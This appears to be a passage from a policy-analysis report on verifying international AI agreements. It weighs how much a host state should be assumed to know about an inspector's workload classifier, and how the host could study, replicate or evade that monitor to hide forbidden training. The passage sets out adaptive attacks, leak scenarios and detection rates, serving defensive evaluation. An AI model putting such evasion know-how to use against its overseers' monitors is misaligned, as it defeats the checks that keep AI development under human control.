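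A secret classifier is much harder for a host to accept, because the host cannot rule out that the program was written to accuse it unfairly or to extract details of its models from the readings. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (2014) describes a partial remedy from nuclear verification, a device called the Red Box that signs sensor data. The host can then review the data and remove sensitive parts if necessary, and the inspector can still trust that the rest is authentic. The Red Box protects the data but does not show the host how the inspector will judge them. For a workload monitor, the host's right to remove data would also need a strict limit, since a cheating host would remove the parts that showed training.

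Another approach is to run the inspector's program in a sealed room and release only a short verdict. Nuclear inspectors have used a similar system called CIVET, which analysed radiation readings from warheads and gave inspectors only a pass or fail. But both sides could inspect CIVET's simple hardware, and they had developed its software together, so the program was not secret. According to Cankaya, three decades of work on electronics that rival states would both trust succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

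With zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, the host could prove that a known program gives a certain result on its committed data without revealing the data. Cankaya treats them as a possible replacement for the sealed room. Using published speeds for a model with 13 billion weights, he estimates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. But in the standard form of the method the program is public, so an inspector who wanted a proof that a classifier had cleared some readings would have to show the host the classifier.

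An inspector could also commit to a secret classifier by giving the host a hash of it before each period and handing over the program at the end. The host could then confirm that the program matched the hash and run it on its own copies of the readings to check every verdict. This would expose an unfair classifier, but only after the inspector had used it, and it would not stop the inspector from analysing the readings in other ways at its own site. Each disclosure would also give the host another classifier to study, so the inspector would need a replacement whose weaknesses the host could not infer from the old one.

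## Whether evaluators should assume full knowledge by default

An evaluator has to choose a threat model before anyone can know what the host has learned. Rahman and Tajdari treat full knowledge of the classifier as a "disaster scenario" that begins with theft from the regulator. They rank only one scenario as worse, in which the developer also swaps the classifier for a backdoored version and compromises the hardware. A forum post responding to their paper argues that states that distrust each other will accept only a classifier both can inspect, so the host receives it as a condition of the agreement and has no need to steal it. On that view, full knowledge is the normal case, and a test against a less informed attacker overstates how well the classifier would work.

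### When the host receives the classifier by right

Each view is right about some attackers. A cloud tenant could probably get the provider's classifier only through theft or a leak. A state that runs the classifier on its own machines, or reviews every update before it takes effect, already has the program.

The forum post's argument is weaker if the host admits only a sensor and the inspector analyses the readings at home, because the host can then vet the sensor without seeing the analysis program.

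The host's remaining reason to see the program is that it must answer for the verdicts, and this reason is much stronger after an accusation. If the inspector announces that the host has trained a forbidden model, the host will deny it and other members will ask for proof. The readings alone prove little to anyone who cannot see how the classifier scored them, so the inspector would probably have to disclose the classifier. The inspector can avoid this by using the classifier only as a tip-off and basing any accusation on what inspectors find on site.

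An evaluator can therefore settle much of the dispute by reading the agreement. Full knowledge is the right assumption if the program runs on the host's site, if the host must approve it, or if the inspector would have to publish it to prove a violation. In the last case, the assumption applies from the first contested accusation.

### Whether full knowledge takes an insider

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) makes a careful case against assuming full attacker knowledge by default. It discusses image classifiers protected by a tampering check, a second program that looks for signs that someone has altered the input. Other researchers had demanded that designers of such checks show that even an attacker who knows about the check cannot get past it.

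Miller and colleagues reply that when a defence is not public, an attacker could learn every detail of it, including the threshold, only from a well-placed insider. They think it unreasonable to expect a statistical program to defeat an insider. Organisations have other protections against insiders, such as telling each employee only what the job requires and watching staff with sensitive access. Anyone who wants to test against full knowledge should test those protections at the same time.

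They add that even an insider cannot predict a random choice. A defender could install several tampering checks and use the computer's clock to select one for each input. An attacker could send more inputs, hoping one meets a check it can evade, but that takes more work.

Their third objection is that the demand may be impossible to meet, because the attacker knows everything about the defence while the defender knows nothing about the attack. The demand also leaves out false alarms.

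Instead of full knowledge, they propose assuming an attacker who knows the classifier but not the tampering check. Good classifiers for a given task are often common knowledge, and an attacker can imitate one by querying it. The attacker usually has no way to query the check, and in 2019 nobody had shown that an imitation of a check would behave like the original. But that gap in the research is weak evidence of what a well-funded laboratory could do.

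In their figures for one tampering check, an attacker who knew only the classifier got at most about 13% of altered images past both the classifier and the check, while an attacker who knew everything got about 25% past. Keeping the check secret roughly halved the attacker's success, but the check still caught about three-quarters of the fully informed attacks. The check's designers also built the fully informed attack, and later re-tests of other defences have found that designers' own tests often miss stronger attacks.

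The insider argument is much weaker when the attacker is a state. Recruiting insiders is part of an intelligence service's job, and an international inspectorate may well employ citizens of the states it inspects. Joint vetting also gives the host's engineers insider knowledge with the inspector's consent. Miller and colleagues limit their claim to defences that are not common knowledge, which excludes a jointly approved classifier.

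The point about randomness still holds, but it is consistent with the default, because a white-box attacker as defined here may not know a named random draw. Randomness can work better against a host than against the attacker that Miller and colleagues describe. That attacker can keep sending altered images until one happens to meet a check that it beats, whereas a host can't risk many live failures.

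### What real attackers do

The broader objection is that researchers study a kind of attacker that hardly exists. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), who work at universities and at companies including Meta and Norton, argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that people who defeat working systems mostly guess, use simple tricks or rely on expertise in their field.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for attacks of the kind researchers study and found none. They then obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the software gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. They found that the vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. A small sample of the rest used techniques known for decades.

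They also studied a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, so the number of queries was a poor measure of their effort.

Two other works reach similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks described as "real-world" and reports that many involved no malicious attacker, because academics carried them out as demonstrations. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns network intrusion detectors. Outsiders cannot inspect or query these detectors, and their features are too interdependent for an attacker to set freely.

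Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that evaluators should weigh the resources an attack takes against what the attacker gains. Full knowledge is hard to acquire, so a defence that works only against less informed attackers still has value. They also describe "invisible" systems, whose users may never learn whether, when or why the system reacted to them. A host whose readings go to a classifier in another country is in much the same position.

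These are good reasons for a company to worry about common threats first, but the attackers in these records are mostly criminals with many possible victims and little to gain from each. A host has one detector to beat and may spend years on it. Apruzzese and colleagues make an exception for systems whose code is public, because full knowledge of them is easy to acquire. A classifier on the host's own machines is at least as easy for the host to study, and a successful evasion would give the host a model that the agreement denies to everyone else. The gain is high and the cost is low, so the attack is likely under the cost test they recommend.

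The record is also incomplete because an incident database contains only attacks that someone noticed. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper in 2023, they asked in their slides whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Their evidence should still concern inspectors, because real attackers look for the easiest way through the whole system, and the classifier may not be the weakest part. A host might forge the readings or train on chips it never declared. An evaluator who spends the whole budget on white-box attacks against the classifier could miss both. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore recommend stating the attacker's knowledge of every component as "perfect", "limited" or "zero".

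### How many attempts, and how much each one teaches

In a 2004 article, the American legal scholar Peter Swire offered a way to decide such disputes case by case. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he started from two slogans that cannot both hold everywhere: "there is no security through obscurity," from computer experts, and "loose lips sink ships," from wartime.

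Swire asks how much disclosure would help attackers find a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it would help defenders fix it. He uses open-source software as the model for cases where disclosure mainly helps defenders, and military secrets for cases where it mainly helps attackers. If it helps both, the parties have to weigh the two effects, and if it helps neither, the information may as well be public.

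He then explains why computer security so often favours openness. Secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well when attackers can easily probe a defence many times and learn from each attempt, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software.

Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, a message to a security mailing list, objected that Swire was using "attack" to mean both an attempt to compromise somebody's running computer and the study of a program to find flaws. Researchers usually do the latter on their own machines, where they control the program completely and can return it to any earlier state, so changing itself in response to probing does not protect the program. Swire pointed out that some software runs only on someone else's system, where the attacker has no continuous access.

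A host's live attempts and private trials correspond to Aitel's two senses. If only live attempts are counted, a workload classifier resembles a military secret, because the host may get only one or two before it is exposed. But the host can also run private trials, and because no inspector can limit their number, the classifier in that respect resembles mass-market software.

The amount learned per attempt differs just as much. If the host finds out only whether inspectors come each month, it learns at most 12 bits a year. A replica that reports scores from 400 trees gives nearly nine bits per window, so 300 short private trials, scored on one window each, could yield up to 2,600 bits in about 25 hours of chip time. But those bits describe the replica, so they help the host only to the extent that the replica is accurate.

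Evaluators will seldom know the real figures. In a comment on the security specialist Adam Shostack's blog, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack. He also accepted that there is less reason to keep a defence secret if attackers need only good-enough information. A host probably needs no more than that, because it can keep testing a rough idea until it works.

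Swire's conditions therefore support assuming full knowledge for any classifier that the host holds or can copy accurately. They support some reliance on secrecy if the inspector keeps the classifier at its own site and rarely reacts to its results, and the classifier's training data differ from anything the host can collect.

According to Cybersecurity Wiki, Swire concluded that disclosure does little for defenders who know one another and have a chain of command that can install fixes. An inspectorate fits that description, and it can give the classifier to chosen test teams without publishing it. It can assume in testing that the host knows the classifier while still keeping the classifier as secret as it can.

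### Doubt as a deterrent

A test that assumes the host has full knowledge leaves out the deterrent effect of the host's doubts. A host that cannot tell whether its replica of the classifier is accurate may decide not to cheat, even if its disguise would have worked. Swire called surveillance the one clear area in which everything depends on keeping sources and methods secret.

Under a monitoring agreement, the host knows where the sensors are and what they measure, so only the analysis can be secret. Uncertainty about the analysis deters the host only if its leaders feel uncertain, and an inspector cannot measure how confident they are. They may trust a laboratory that tells them what they want to hear. If the host has stolen the classifier, the inspector is relying on doubts the host no longer has.

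An evaluator can say that a secret classifier probably deters some hosts, because they can't be sure of evading it. But the evaluator should treat this deterrence as a possible bonus and not raise the detection rate to account for it.

### A standard that no classifier passes

If evaluators insist on assuming that the attacker has full knowledge, they may reject every existing classifier. Rahman and Tajdari's fully informed attacker cut detection of the best disguise to 6%, and no published classifier has withstood a long search by such an attacker. An inspector with no classifier would have to demand more intrusive access, which the host may refuse.

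This objection conflates what the attacker knows with the score the detector must achieve. Miller and colleagues were responding to a demand that they interpreted as requiring nearly perfect detection with few false alarms. An evaluator can assume the attacker has full knowledge and still accept a modest score. If exposure would harm the host ten times as much as a successful run would benefit it, a detector that exposes 15% of forbidden runs would be enough to deter the host.

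A classifier that falls short even of that can help inspectors choose which buildings to visit. The agreement can then rest on measures that work even if the host understands them completely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours one such measure, a limit on how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips. The chips in a group of 128, for example, might have fast links to each other but an outside connection too slow for anything except the text that users send and receive. Large training runs need groups of chips to exchange far more data than that. The limit requires physical access and monitoring but no access to the host's code.

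The objection still has some force in negotiations. A delegation that hears "6%" may reject a tool that would have stopped most hosts most of the time, particularly hosts that never see the classifier. Evaluators can reduce this risk by reporting results for weaker attackers next to the full-knowledge result, provided they also state what would have to remain secret for the better results to apply.

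### Full knowledge except for named secrets

Given these arguments, a workable rule is for evaluators to assume that the host knows everything about the detector except the items on a short written list. Each item needs a reason why the host doesn't know it and an estimate of how long that will last. Evaluators give the test team any information that lacks either one.

A reason for assuming that the host lacks some piece of knowledge must describe something that stops the host from learning it. "The host has never shown interest" and "nobody has published it" don't meet this standard. The threshold cannot be treated as secret if the host can calculate it from an agreed false-alarm rate, nor can the features if the literature describes them. The table shows entries that could qualify.

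| Secret | Why the host lacks it | Expected lifetime | How the inspector would notice a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which records the inspector will audit | The inspector has not chosen yet | Until it announces the choice | There is nothing to leak before the choice |
| Signing key in the sensor | The device erases the key if someone opens it | Until the next check of the seals, at most | A broken seal, if the host left one |
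| Parameters of the current classifier | They stay at the inspector's site, with few staff | Until the next retraining | Probably not at all |

The last entry is the weakest, because the inspector would keep trusting a secret it had already lost. The inspector should therefore list a planned end date for the parameters instead of waiting for evidence of a leak. When the inspector replaces a version, the old one comes off the list, so the test team receives every retired version.

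Averaging the detection rate over the chance of a leak hides the danger, because the host knows whether it has the detector's parameters and can choose when to cheat. Suppose the detector exposes 70% of forbidden runs if the host lacks the parameters and 6% if it has them, and that there is a 10% chance of a leak. The average is about 64%, but if the host cheats only when it has the parameters, the inspector will expose 6% of the cheating that takes place. The 10% still matters as the chance that the host gets an opportunity to cheat with little risk of exposure.

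This is worse if the host is patient, because it can wait for a leak. A host that fears falling behind a rival may not wait, and would then face the 70%.

### One detector under three assumptions

Suppose an inspector has a vetted current probe in the host's building and runs the classifier at its own site, retraining it every 90 days. The best disguise cuts training speed by 60%, so a 90-day run takes 225 days. Exposure would again harm the host ten times as much as success would benefit it, so a chance of exposure above about 10% should deter the host. The detection figures are invented, cover the whole run, and all assume the same false-alarm rate.

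| What the evaluator assumes the host knows | Chance of exposing the run | Advice to the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor and the design, but no version of the parameters | 70% | Rely on the classifier |
| Everything except the current parameters | 40% | Rely on it as long as retraining stays on schedule |
| Everything | 6% | Use it only to choose where to inspect |

Under the first assumption, the detector has far more power than deterrence requires, so the evaluator could advise the inspector to raise the alarm threshold and give up some detection for fewer false accusations.

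Under the second, the host has studied every retired version of the classifier and tuned its disguise to them. Its run would last through at least three versions, and it could not have tested the disguise against the later ones. The evaluator's advice should state the conditions on which the 40% rate depends. Each new version needs an adaptive test before it goes into service, and the host must not see updates in advance. Few people should have access to the parameters, because a long-term source inside the inspectorate would give the host every version and lower the rate to 6%.

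Under the third, the chance of exposure is below 10%, so cheating is worthwhile for the host. The inspector needs another check that still works when the host knows all about it, such as repeating a random sample of the declared computations. If that audit alone would expose 20% of such runs, independently of the classifier, the two together would expose about 25%, and most of the deterrence would come from the audit.

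A wrong assumption in either direction can do harm. An inspector that wrongly assumes the first row applies thinks it has a 70% chance of exposing a run when it has 6%, and may not discover the mistake until the host has a finished model. An inspector that wrongly assumes the third row applies pays for audits it did not need, and may lose the whole agreement if the host refuses to allow them.

The second row has the advantage that the inspector can check some of the conditions from its own records. If the next version of the classifier is not ready after 90 days, the current parameters have passed their planned lifetime, and the advice in the third row applies from day 91.
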